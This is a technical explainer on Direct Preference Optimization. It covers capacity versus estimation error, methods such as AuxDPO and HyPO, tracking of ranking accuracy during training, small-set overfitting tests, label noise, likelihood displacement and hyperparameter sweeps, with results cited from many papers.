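For d = 100, k = 5 and n = 100,000, and ignoring constant factors, DPO's error is d/n = 0.001 and two-stage training's is k log d / n = 0.00023, so DPO's is about four times as large. An experimenter who saw only that two-stage training did better could easily attribute the difference to a policy that is too small. More data would separate the two explanations, because doubling the number of pairs halves an error of order d/n but does not change an error caused by limited capacity.

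The comparison favours ordinary reward models less than the k log d / n figure suggests, because that figure requires an estimator that may use only k features and searches for the best set, which quickly becomes impractical as d grows. A practical alternative that penalises the total size of the coefficients has a guarantee of order √(k log d / n), or 0.015 in the example, which is worse than DPO's. The lower limit on DPO's error holds only once n exceeds roughly d² log d, and at those sample sizes the practical estimator's guarantee is never better than that limit. A reward model fitted in the usual way, without any preference for sparse solutions, has a guarantee of order d/n, like DPO. The theorem therefore shows that a simple reward can be easier to learn than the matching policy if the learner exploits the simplicity. Whether ordinary transformer training does so is an empirical question.

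### What carries over to large models

The result about nearest rewards holds for any policy class, including transformers, provided that training reaches the minimum. The other results need further assumptions. The sample-size bounds assume fixed features that enter linearly, whereas a transformer's features change as it trains. They also assume a dataset in which the second token of every response repeats the first. Shi and colleagues say that their main theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens, although they expect the intuition to hold. Their experiments use a 774-million-parameter model, with frozen layers to test the capacity cases and small datasets to test the bounds.

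Much of *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* relies on a linear approximation around the reference model. The approximation improves as β grows, because a large β keeps the weights close to their starting values. But developers often use values such as 0.1, where a strong preference can move the policy a long way. In the three-response example, the approximation puts the best two-stage policy at βt = −0.5, which gives the best response a probability of 51% when β = 1. The exact optimum for that β is close to t = −1, where the probability is 66%.

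The paper's general argument for a capacity limit is that a model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can't express every reward function. That is true of every language model and is little help in judging a particular dataset. A model with 8 billion trainable weights and a few hundred thousand pairs has far more weights than training responses. If the gradients for those responses are linearly independent, then in the same linear approximation a small change in the weights can give the training responses any implicit rewards. A capacity limit on the training pairs would then be surprising in a fully trainable model of that size, though quite possible on the wider population of prompts or with most of the weights frozen.

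### AuxDPO as an intervention on the suspected cause

If DPO fails because the policy can't express the true reward, giving the loss extra freedom to express it should help. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proposes such a method, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of every response in the training set. The finished policy does not include the offsets.

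Without a constraint, the offsets could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore limits them to the part of the reward that does not affect two-stage training. In the linear approximation, the two-stage optimum depends on the rewards only through a sum over responses of probability times reward times gradient. Offsets that contribute zero to this sum leave the optimum unchanged, so they can absorb what the policy cannot express.

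In the three-response example, the constraint forces responses 1 and 2 to share an offset and leaves response 3's offset free. Setting βt = −0.5, with the shared offset 1.5 above that of response 3, fits all three pairs exactly, so the counts no longer matter. Consistent with this, AuxDPO reached t = −0.50 in the reported runs with both balanced and unbalanced counts. With unbalanced counts, IPO moved in the wrong direction, as DPO did, but less far. The paper describes AuxDPO's result as the correct ordering, but the resulting probabilities of 19%, 51% and 30% place response 3 above response 1, as any negative t does.

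The researchers then trained three language models in two settings. In the first, they trained and tested on separate parts of the same benchmark. In the second, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and tested on the benchmarks. The figures are percentage changes in ranking accuracy relative to the model before preference training.

| Model | Benchmark | Same benchmark: DPO | Same benchmark: AuxDPO | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: AuxDPO |
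|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | +57.1 | +63.3 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | +56.0 | +66.7 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | +39.6 | +45.8 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | +77.2 | +86.4 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +53.1 | +61.8 | +11.3 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | +55.1 | +65.3 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. It also did better when the models generated answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on the same data with AuxDPO.

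If limited capacity explains AuxDPO's advantage, the advantage should grow as the number of trainable weights shrinks. The researchers varied the share of trainable layers from 25% to 100% and added two tighter settings, one with only the last layer trainable and one with a small adapter in that layer. They describe AuxDPO's lead in the two tightest settings as significant, which fits the prediction. But the lead remained with all weights trainable, and it was generally larger after training on UltraFeedback than after training on the benchmark itself. Limited capacity alone doesn't predict that difference between datasets. Better generalisation from noisy or mismatched data would explain it at least as well.

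The mechanism also has a problem in large models. If the gradients for the training responses are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. In practice the researchers replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch and add a term that rewards non-zero offsets, "to avoid the trivial solution". So the offsets that produced these results probably don't meet the condition the theory requires. The penalty does seem to matter, since reducing it a hundredfold on Llama 3.2 1B cut the MMLU-Pro gain from 45.8% to 39.3%, about the same as DPO's. But these results are all accuracies on held-out pairs, which depend on estimation error as well as capacity. Evidence for a capacity limit would have to come from the training pairs, as a DPO loss that stays above the level set by rater disagreement however long and carefully the model is trained.

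## Following individual preference pairs through a training run

Checking the same training pairs repeatedly during a run can show whether a model keeps ranking some of them wrongly however long it trains. Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, which are small or old by present standards. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers chose between two replies from an assistant. They fine-tuned each model on this dataset to make a reference model, then trained it with DPO, using three random seeds per model for both steps. GPT-2 and Pythia made five passes (epochs) through the data, but Llama 2 made only one because of the compute required.

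Chen and colleagues sorted a random sample of 1,000 training pairs into four groups by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked the pair correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the step with the lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out pairs, which developers use to decide when to stop training). Up to that step, the loss fell and the reward margins grew in every group except the pairs that had gone from right to wrong. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after that step. Most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch, so the model corrected most of the wrongly ranked pairs while validation loss was rising.

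Before fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B gives the chosen response the higher probability in 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs. If the reference model was similar, correcting a tenth of the pairs it ranked wrongly would raise accuracy by about five percentage points, minus the share of pairs that went from right to wrong during training.

### How far the loss has to fall

Let c be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected response, and m the log-ratio of chosen to rejected under the model in training. The DPO loss on the pair is then

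loss = −log σ( β (m + c) ).

At the start m equals −c and the loss has its usual value of 0.693. The ranking is correct once m reaches zero. Because the loss falls steadily as m rises, that happens exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc).

At β = 0.1, the loss threshold is 0.313 for c = 10, as in the earlier example pair, and 0.0067 for c = 50. Chen and colleagues call this dependence on the reference model highly ill-conditioned, because a moderate error in the reference model pushes the threshold close to zero.

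The average loss can therefore fall a lot while few rankings change. Suppose the wrongly ranked pairs in a dataset have values of c spread evenly between 0 and 50, and training moves every pair by 5 nats in the right direction. At β = 0.1, every margin is now 0.5 and the average loss has dropped by about a third, to 0.474, but only the 10% of pairs with c below 5 have flipped. Moving every pair by 20 nats would reduce the loss to 0.127 and still leave 60% of the pairs in the wrong order.

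The threshold comes from algebra alone, so it doesn't show how hard a given loss is to reach. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the threshold for c = 50 from 0.0067 to 0.474, but the log-ratio still has to move 50 nats. β changes how quickly the update weight, σ(−margin), fades as the log-ratio moves. For plain gradient descent on a single pair, if each unit of update weight moves the log-ratio by the same amount, reaching a margin z takes a number of steps proportional to z + e^z − 1. At β = 0.1, the pair with c = 50 then takes 56 times as many steps to flip as the pair with c = 10, although its log-ratio has to move only five times as far. At β = 0.01, it takes 5.6 times as many. Pairs in a real run share model parameters and affect one another, so these figures are only a rough guide to relative speed.

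### Which response moves

A margin can grow because the chosen response gains probability or because the rejected one loses it. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argue from the gradient that DPO mostly does the second. They write x₁ for the policy's probability for the chosen response divided by the reference model's, and x₂ for the same ratio for the rejected response, so that the loss becomes −log[ x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) ]. Differentiating with respect to each ratio and dividing the results gives

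(gradient for x₁) / (gradient for x₂) = x₂ / x₁ in absolute size.

Training usually makes x₁ larger than 1 and x₂ smaller than 1, so the loss is more sensitive to x₂. In State A of the earlier example, x₁ is e² and x₂ is e⁻³, and the gradient for the rejected response is about 150 times the gradient for the chosen one. Feng and colleagues argue that this is why models trained with DPO learn to avoid bad responses more readily than they learn to write good ones. They also use it to explain why results depend so much on the fine-tuning before DPO, since the size and direction of the gradient vary with the starting probabilities.

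Feng and colleagues' derivation is correct, but they ran no experiments, and the asymmetry comes from their choice of variables. Training changes weights, which act on log-probabilities, and the loss is equally sensitive to a one-nat rise in the chosen response's log-probability and a one-nat fall in the rejected one's. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes real networks more usefully, by treating DPO on offline data as ordinary fine-tuning with a separate step size for each response. The step sizes adapt during training, and the rejected response's is negative. Under this description, any asymmetry must come from how positive and negative steps affect the network.

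An asymmetry between chosen and rejected responses appears in practice. In the reasoning experiments of *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), the implicit reward of the chosen responses stopped growing late in DPO training, while that of the rejected responses fell sharply. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell toward zero.

### Why so few rankings change

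Chen and colleagues blame the objective, which they call "ill-formulated to induce a high ranking accuracy in practice". But HH-RLHF has one label per pair, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* notes that the DPO loss on such a pair always pushes the log-ratio toward the chosen response. The exact optimum would therefore rank every training pair correctly. If the reference model hinders correct ranking, it does so by slowing training, which is an optimisation problem even though it originates in the objective.

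The late improvement suggests that capacity was not limiting the training rankings, because the same run reached weights in later epochs that rank more of these pairs correctly. It doesn't show whether capacity was the limit for pairs that were still wrong after five epochs, or for Llama 2, which trained for only one. It also doesn't show that the model could represent a rule that ranks new pairs correctly, since it may have memorised the training labels one by one.

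Stopping at the lowest validation loss is also a choice, not a failure to optimise. Chen and colleagues could have kept lowering the training loss, but the loss on new pairs would have risen. On this reading, most of the uncorrected rankings come from estimation error, and with more pairs or cleaner labels, training could continue for longer before validation loss started to rise.

Measuring the update weight of each uncorrected pair at the stopping point would help to separate these readings. If the reference model is slowing training, these pairs should have positive margins and weights well below 0.5. It would also help to continue training and follow held-out pairs with similar values of c. If only the training pairs flip, the model is memorising. If both flip, the run stopped too early or moved too slowly. With a capacity limit, the loss on the uncorrected training pairs would level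 off above the threshold, whatever the learning rate.

Chen and colleagues publish losses for a few Pythia pairs, which is enough to try the first measurement because a pair's weight equals 1 − e^(−loss). The losses below are averages over three seeds at the lowest validation loss. The weights are approximate because they are calculated from these averages, as if every seed had the same loss.

| Topic of the prompt | c (nats) | Loss | Update weight |
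|---|---|---|---|
| VPN services | 457.6 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| Bath toys | 423.4 | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| Brainwashing | 418.7 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Piano | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Austria | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Receptionists | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The three pairs with very large c all have losses above the starting value of 0.693. On average, training moved them in the wrong direction and increased their update weights, so fading updates can't explain why these pairs stayed wrong. Updates from other pairs must have outweighed theirs. Response length may explain this. In the VPN pair, the chosen response is a paragraph of more than 100 words and the rejected one is "You're welcome." If training lowered every token's log-probability by 0.2 nats, a 150-token response would lose 30 nats and a four-token response less than 1. At β = 0.1, that difference would produce a loss of about 3.

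It is also unclear whether training should flip the ranking of the VPN pair. To rank it correctly, the model would have to make "You're welcome." less likely than one particular long paragraph, and no sensible assistant would assign such probabilities. Chen and colleagues observe that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones, so the correction rate is low partly because ranking is measured by raw probability.

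Three extreme pairs are a small sample, and most values of c are probably far smaller. The full distribution of update weights among uncorrected pairs would be more informative.

### Weakening the reference model's influence

A more direct test of the reference model's role is to change its influence and train again. Chen and colleagues multiply c in the loss by a factor γ:

loss = −log σ( β (m + γc) ).

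Standard DPO has γ = 1, and at γ = 0 the reference model drops out. The loss threshold for a correct ranking becomes −log σ(βγc). For a pair with c = 10 and β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.313 at γ = 1 and 0.693 at γ = 0.

| γ | Loss at the start | Weight at the start | Loss at which the ranking flips | Weight at the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.313 | 0.73 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
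| 2 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B at nine values of γ from 0 to 2 and compared the best model for each, mainly to study how ranking accuracy relates to win rate. With one label per pair, every non-negative γ has an optimum that ranks all the training pairs correctly. Differences in ranking between the trained models therefore come from how training proceeded and when it stopped.

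In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) test the reference model's influence more selectively. They call it "premature satisfaction" when updates on a pair fade while the pair is still in the wrong order. Their remedy, HyPO, sets the reference log-ratio to zero for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly and leaves it unchanged for the others. In Chen and colleagues' notation, γ is 0 for the first kind of pair and 1 for the second.

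With the same Llama 3 8B starting model, data and hyperparameters, HyPO ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. It also won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with the DPO model. The evaluation pairs were not used in training, so memorisation doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. But HyPO reduced the number of DPO's ranking errors by only about a tenth, which leaves most of them unexplained. HyPO also gives misranked pairs larger updates at the same learning rate, so DPO with a higher learning rate might have produced some of the same gain.

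The full method's benchmark gains are larger but less useful for diagnosis, because it also uses a better reference model and an extra fixed margin. In the Llama 3 ablation, it beat DPO by 8.9 points on average, and clipping the reference term alone accounted for 4.7 of those points.

A better reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues measured c on UltraFeedback with three versions of Llama 3 8B. Even the strongest, which had already had another kind of preference training, favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

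### Pairs that are hard for every model

*FocalPO* lowers the weight of pairs with a negative reward margin. Its models had higher win rates than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language-model judge (49.8% against 47.5% for Llama 3 8B, and 20.1% against 18.6% for Mistral 7B). Raising the weight of those pairs instead gave worse results than DPO. These findings conflict with HyPO less than they seem to, because the two methods select pairs by different measures. HyPO strengthens the updates on pairs that the reference model misranks, whereas FocalPO weakens them on pairs where training has moved the model's preference in the wrong direction. The VPN pair is in both groups, so HyPO would strengthen its updates and FocalPO would weaken them.

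Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) offer a capacity explanation for such pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They recorded the step at which the reward margin of each of 300 held-out pairs rose above 0.4 and stayed there, in ten runs of each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs, despite different training subsets and seeds. Reward margins leave out the reference model's initial ranking, so the threshold for a correct ranking can't explain this order.

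Leaving out the hardest pairs improved the trained models. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, which counts against mislabelling as the main reason these pairs do harm. Changing the learning rate did not help either. Qwen 2.5 models did best when trained on 64% of the data at 3 billion parameters and 81% at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues infer that the hardest pairs exceed a small model's capacity.

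However, they measured success by a win rate scored by a reward model, and a larger model may also generalise better from the same noisy pairs. Flipping all the labels in a group would not help if the group mixed right, wrong and arbitrary labels. To establish a capacity limit, they would have to show that the 3-billion-parameter model can't fit the hard pairs even after long training on them. In the Pythia runs, the late corrections on training pairs are some evidence against such a limit.

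### When better rankings go with worse answers

Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate during one epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B. At each checkpoint, the model answered 500 prompts from the training data, and GPT-4 judged its answers against the reference model's. The two measures rose together early in training. Later, as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

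The models trained with different values of γ followed the same pattern: ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the reference model's influence was strong (γ of 1.25 or more), but stopped doing so as the weights moved further from the reference model's. With 500 prompts, the sampling error of a single win rate is about 2 percentage points. All these results come from one model size, one dataset and one judge.

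The win rate began to fall while the loss on held-out pairs was still falling, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense, where estimation error raises the held-out loss. The training loss also kept falling, which a capacity limit or a poor optimiser would have prevented. The objective is more likely to be at fault. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pre-training. The DPO loss would not reflect this damage, because it depends only on the two responses in each pair.

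## Overfitting a small preference set

An ordinary training run that leaves some pairs wrongly ranked doesn't show whether the model could have fitted them. An experimenter can find out by training on just a few of those pairs to see whether the model can memorise them. Engineers have long checked new training code this way, because a network that can't memorise ten examples usually has a bug.

### The procedure

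1. Draw about 32 pairs from the real training set, no more than one per prompt. Read them, and remove any pair whose two responses are the same.
2. Turn off weight decay, dropout and early stopping. Keep the objective, the reference model and β from the real run, and hold the learning rate constant after a short warm-up.
3. Train for at least several hundred updates, and go on until every pair's loss is below 0.01 or the average has clearly stopped falling.
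4. At intervals, pause and score the whole set with the current weights. For each pair, record the loss, reward accuracy, ranking accuracy and the log-probability of each response. Sample a few answers to the same prompts as well.
5. Repeat with 1, 16, 256 and 4,096 pairs, each set containing the smaller ones.
6. Repeat every size with random labels, tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the chosen and rejected responses.

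The target in step 3 is arbitrary but demanding. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.01 requires a reward margin of 4.6, so the log-ratio between the two responses has to move 46 nats. A shift that large corrects any pair that the reference model misranks by less than 46 nats.

The separate scoring in step 4 matters because training programs usually log accuracy on each batch just before updating on it. During the first pass, the logged accuracy is for pairs the model has not yet trained on, so memorisation shows up only from the second pass.

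The reference model should stay when other regularisers are removed, because it is part of the objective under test. It may slow overfitting. *THaLLE* (2024), a technical report on models for financial exams, found that DPO overfitted more slowly than ordinary fine-tuning and suggested the reference model as the reason. But with one label per pair, the loss can still approach zero.

### Random labels

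The coin-toss control comes from image recognition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of a standard set of small images with random ones, so there was no pattern to learn, and trained the usual networks with their usual settings. An Inception network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on new ones, chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet, a similar network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

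In those runs, the networks began to fit the random labels only after several passes through the data, and then converged quickly, so an experimenter who stopped early would have seen a failure. AlexNet, an older network, fitted 99.82% of the random labels without weight decay but failed to converge with it. Because the network was the same size both times, the failure came from the regulariser, which is why step 2 removes regularisers.

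The philosophical paper *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if these networks could in effect produce only simple functions, random labels would have caused high training error, but they didn't.

With real preference labels, a model can pass the small-set test by learning a shortcut. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines datasets in which one model wrote every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. In some of these datasets, style alone separates the chosen from the rejected responses almost perfectly. A model can then reach 100% reward accuracy on 4,096 pairs by learning one stylistic rule, which takes little capacity. Swapping the labels on a random half of the pairs removes the shortcut, so the model has to fit the pairs more or less one at a time. Swapping every label doesn't remove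 it, because the same rule works in reverse.

Swapping the label is still a useful test on a single pair, because training should succeed with either label. If it succeeds only when the label agrees with the reference model's ranking, the updates are probably too small to overcome that ranking.

### The floor under contradictory labels

Suppose four people judged one pair and three of them preferred response A. If the training file keeps every vote, the pair appears four times, three times with A as the chosen response and once with B. With z for the reward margin in favour of A, the average loss over the four rows is

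L(z) = −¾ log σ(z) − ¼ log σ(−z).

This is lowest where σ(z) = ¾, which means z = ln 3 = 1.10, and there

L = ¾ × 0.288 + ¼ × 1.386 = 0.562.

The lowest possible average loss on these four rows is 0.56, as in the earlier example of annotators who split 75 to 25, and reward accuracy can't exceed 75%. Widening the margin too far raises the loss. A margin of 3 would give a consistently labelled pair a loss of 0.049, but it gives these rows an average loss of 0.80, above the 0.693 at which training began.

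A few such rows can spoil a small test. If eight of 64 rows come from two pairs with split votes, the loss floor is 8/64 × 0.562 = 0.07. An experimenter who expected a loss near zero might mistake a plateau at 0.07 for a capacity limit.

Labels can also contradict one another even if no pair appears twice. If A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the three margins must add up to zero, so their average loss cannot fall below its starting value of 0.693. Random labels can produce such a cycle, since two of the eight ways to label these three pairs are circular. This is why step 1 allows only one pair per prompt.

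This kind of noise differs from wrong labels on separate pairs, which a large enough model can memorise. Wrong labels still hurt performance on new prompts. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports DPO runs on UltraFeedback with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and increasing shares of flipped labels. After two passes, the win rate against a model trained on clean labels fell from 50.0% with no flips to 34.5% at the highest share.

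### Too few updates

The same experiments show that a model trained too briefly can easily be mistaken for a weak one. After one pass over clean labels, the win rate against the two-pass model was only 37.8%, lower than after two passes with either of the two smaller shares of flipped labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, reports similar results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. In one condition, the model's accuracy at predicting held-out human verdicts rose from 36.5% before training to 46.6% after one pass, 54.4% after two and 55.8% after three, then levelled off.

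The danger is much greater on a small set, because the number of updates shrinks with the number of pairs. The training recipe for Zephyr, the 2023 chat model whose rankings came up earlier, used batches of 32 pairs, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a dataset of about 64,000 pairs. One pass takes 2,000 updates, and three passes take 6,000. Adam-family optimisers move each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. The schedule averages about half the peak rate, so a weight could move about 0.0015 over three passes.

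The same recipe on 32 pairs for three passes makes three updates, so a weight can change by at most 0.0000015. The loss will stay close to 0.693, whatever the model's capacity. To allow the same total change on the small set, the experimenter would need about 6,000 passes or a much larger learning rate, so it makes sense to plan the test in updates rather than passes.

Rounding can stop a model from learning altogether. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. An update of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to a weight of that size is lost to rounding unless the optimiser keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

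### When the test fails

A failure on 16 pairs should send the experimenter to the code, the labels and the step size before anyone mentions capacity.

| What the record shows | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stays at exactly 0.693 | The reference model changes along with the policy; truncation has left two identical texts; or updates round to zero | Log-probabilities under both models before and after one update |
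| Loss is still falling slowly at the end | Too few updates, or too small a learning rate | Ten times as many updates, then ten times the rate |
| Loss jumps about and rises above 0.693 | Learning rate too large | A lower rate and a longer warm-up |
| Loss levels off and a few rows account for it | Contradictory labels | Repeated pairs and circular comparisons |
| Loss falls but reward accuracy falls too | The scoring code has chosen and rejected the wrong way round | One pair worked out by hand |
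| Loss levels off above the label floor at every learning rate, and only in the larger sets | Possibly a capacity limit | The same run with more trainable weights |

Only the last row is evidence about capacity, and it is at best suggestive, since another optimiser might have done better. The set size at which fitting starts to fail helps identify the cause. Bugs tend to appear with a single pair, whereas a capacity limit should appear only when the set contains more than the trainable weights can fit, and at a smaller set size with random labels than with real ones.

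### What a pass rules out

A pass rules out both a capacity limit and an optimisation failure at that set size, because training found weights that separate the pairs. This conclusion doesn't carry over to larger sets. For example, the one-weight policy in the earlier three-response example passes with any single pair but fails with all three.

Memorising labels takes few weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d features each. For 4,096 inputs with 4,096 features, that is about 12,000 weights. The theorem covers networks with a single output, and a language model's policy has more constraints, but the result is consistent with the earlier conclusion that a large, fully trainable model is unlikely to lack the capacity to fit the training pairs.

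The best-documented case of a model fitting a full preference dataset comes from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations, then applied DPO with β = 0.1 to UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four responses to each prompt. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. After one epoch, accuracy on the training set was perfect. This is almost certainly reward accuracy, which the software library they used normally logs. A model of seven billion parameters, trained at an ordinary learning rate, therefore had enough capacity to separate about 64,000 pairs by implicit reward. The result doesn't show whether it could also have ranked every pair correctly by raw probability, the measure on which Zephyr scored 42% on AlpacaFarm.

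Tunstall and colleagues call this strong overfitting and were surprised that it did no harm. The model trained with one pass of DPO scored 7.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, and won 86.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The final model, trained with three passes, scored 7.34 and won 90.6%. But when the earlier fine-tuning had lasted more than one pass, longer DPO training lowered the scores. GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the grades, so some of the improvement may come from fitting GPT-4's preferences.

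*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets. DPO on 97 pairs raised the score for textual overlap with real sonnets by 0.19 points, and DPO on 65 pairs by 0.28. With 325 pairs built from 65 prompts, no later checkpoint beat the starting model. The paper concludes that both the model and the datasets were too small for DPO to achieve much. But an overlap score can't distinguish a model that failed to fit 65 pairs from one that memorised them without writing any better. Reward accuracy on the training pairs would show which happened.

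### How a passed test can go with worse answers

The margin between two responses can grow while both become less likely, as in State B of the earlier example, where the lost probability went to texts outside the pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* describes the extreme case, in which the probability of even the chosen responses goes to zero.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen responses' probability. They produced it with the smallest possible preference set, one prompt with two one-word answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives average probabilities.

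| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen answer's probability: before, and at its lowest | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85, 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65, 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99, 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

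The third row is harmless because the variants differ only in a capital letter or a leading space. In the first row, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" becomes more likely to answer "Yes".

Limited capacity is hard to blame for such falls when a model with eight billion parameters has only one pair to fit, although earlier researchers had listed it among the causes. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a language model scores words. The model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has a vector for each word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden state, and the scores determine the probabilities. Training on one pair pushes the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, which raises the score of every word whose vector points that way.

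An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows this. The vectors are (−2, 1) for No, (−3, 0) for Never and (3, 0) for Yes, and the starting probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Moving the hidden state by the difference between No and Never, (1, 1), changes the score of No by −1, that of Never by −3 and that of Yes by +3. The new probabilities are 0.24 for No, 0.004 for Never and 0.76 for Yes. The log-ratio of No to Never has grown by 2 nats and, at β = 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.598. The model now usually answers Yes, even though both accuracies are perfect.

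Moving the hidden state by (−1, 2) instead would be a better solution. It raises the score of No by 4 and that of Never by 3, and lowers that of Yes by 3, which gives No a probability of 0.96 and still widens the margin. The model can represent the wanted behaviour, but the gradient follows the steepest path to a wider margin, so the failure comes from what the objective leaves out.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states. They sum the hidden states along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs taken from different parts of the score range. The chosen responses lost a great deal of probability in the highest-scoring subsets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of words by which two responses differ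 did not predict these changes. A small set drawn from one end of the range can therefore be misleading about the whole dataset.

The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request in a set, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals. As the loss fell, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 48 nats. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still lists the decline of chosen responses' probability below its level in the starting model as a known problem with DPO.

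A falling log-probability doesn't reliably indicate a problem on its own, though. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate, even though the log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 28 nats. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss raised that log-probability by 29 nats but improved refusals less. An experimenter judging by log-probabilities alone would have picked the worse of these two runs, which is why step 4 includes sampled answers.

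## Sweeping learning rate, beta and training length

A model that can memorise a few dozen pairs may still do badly after an ordinary training run because the settings were poor. A sweep checks for this by repeating the run with the same model and preference pairs but different values of the learning rate, β and the number of updates. These settings interact, so adjusting them one at a time can miss the best combination.

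### What β does to an update

The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair, with respect to the model's weights, is

gradient = −β × σ(−margin) × [ gradient of log p(chosen) − gradient of log p(rejected) ].

The bracketed term directs the update toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) is the update weight from the earlier sections. β scales the whole gradient and also appears inside the margin. A margin of 1 therefore requires a shift of 10 nats in the log-ratio at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01.

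| Shift in the log-ratio | Margin at β = 0.1 | Update weight | Margin at β = 0.01 | Update weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 nats | 1 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 50 nats | 5 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 100 nats | 10 | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.27 |

Once its log-ratio margin has grown by 50 nats, a pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient at β = 0.1, but keeps three quarters of its starting weight at β = 0.01.

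With plain gradient descent, a tenfold cut in β would also make the early updates ten times smaller. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which changes each weight by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares and ε is a tiny constant. If every gradient shrinks tenfold, m and √v both shrink tenfold and the step stays the same. The cancellation isn't perfect, because ε doesn't shrink, and because many training programs cap the size of the gradient before Adam receives it. A larger β makes the gradient hit that cap more often.

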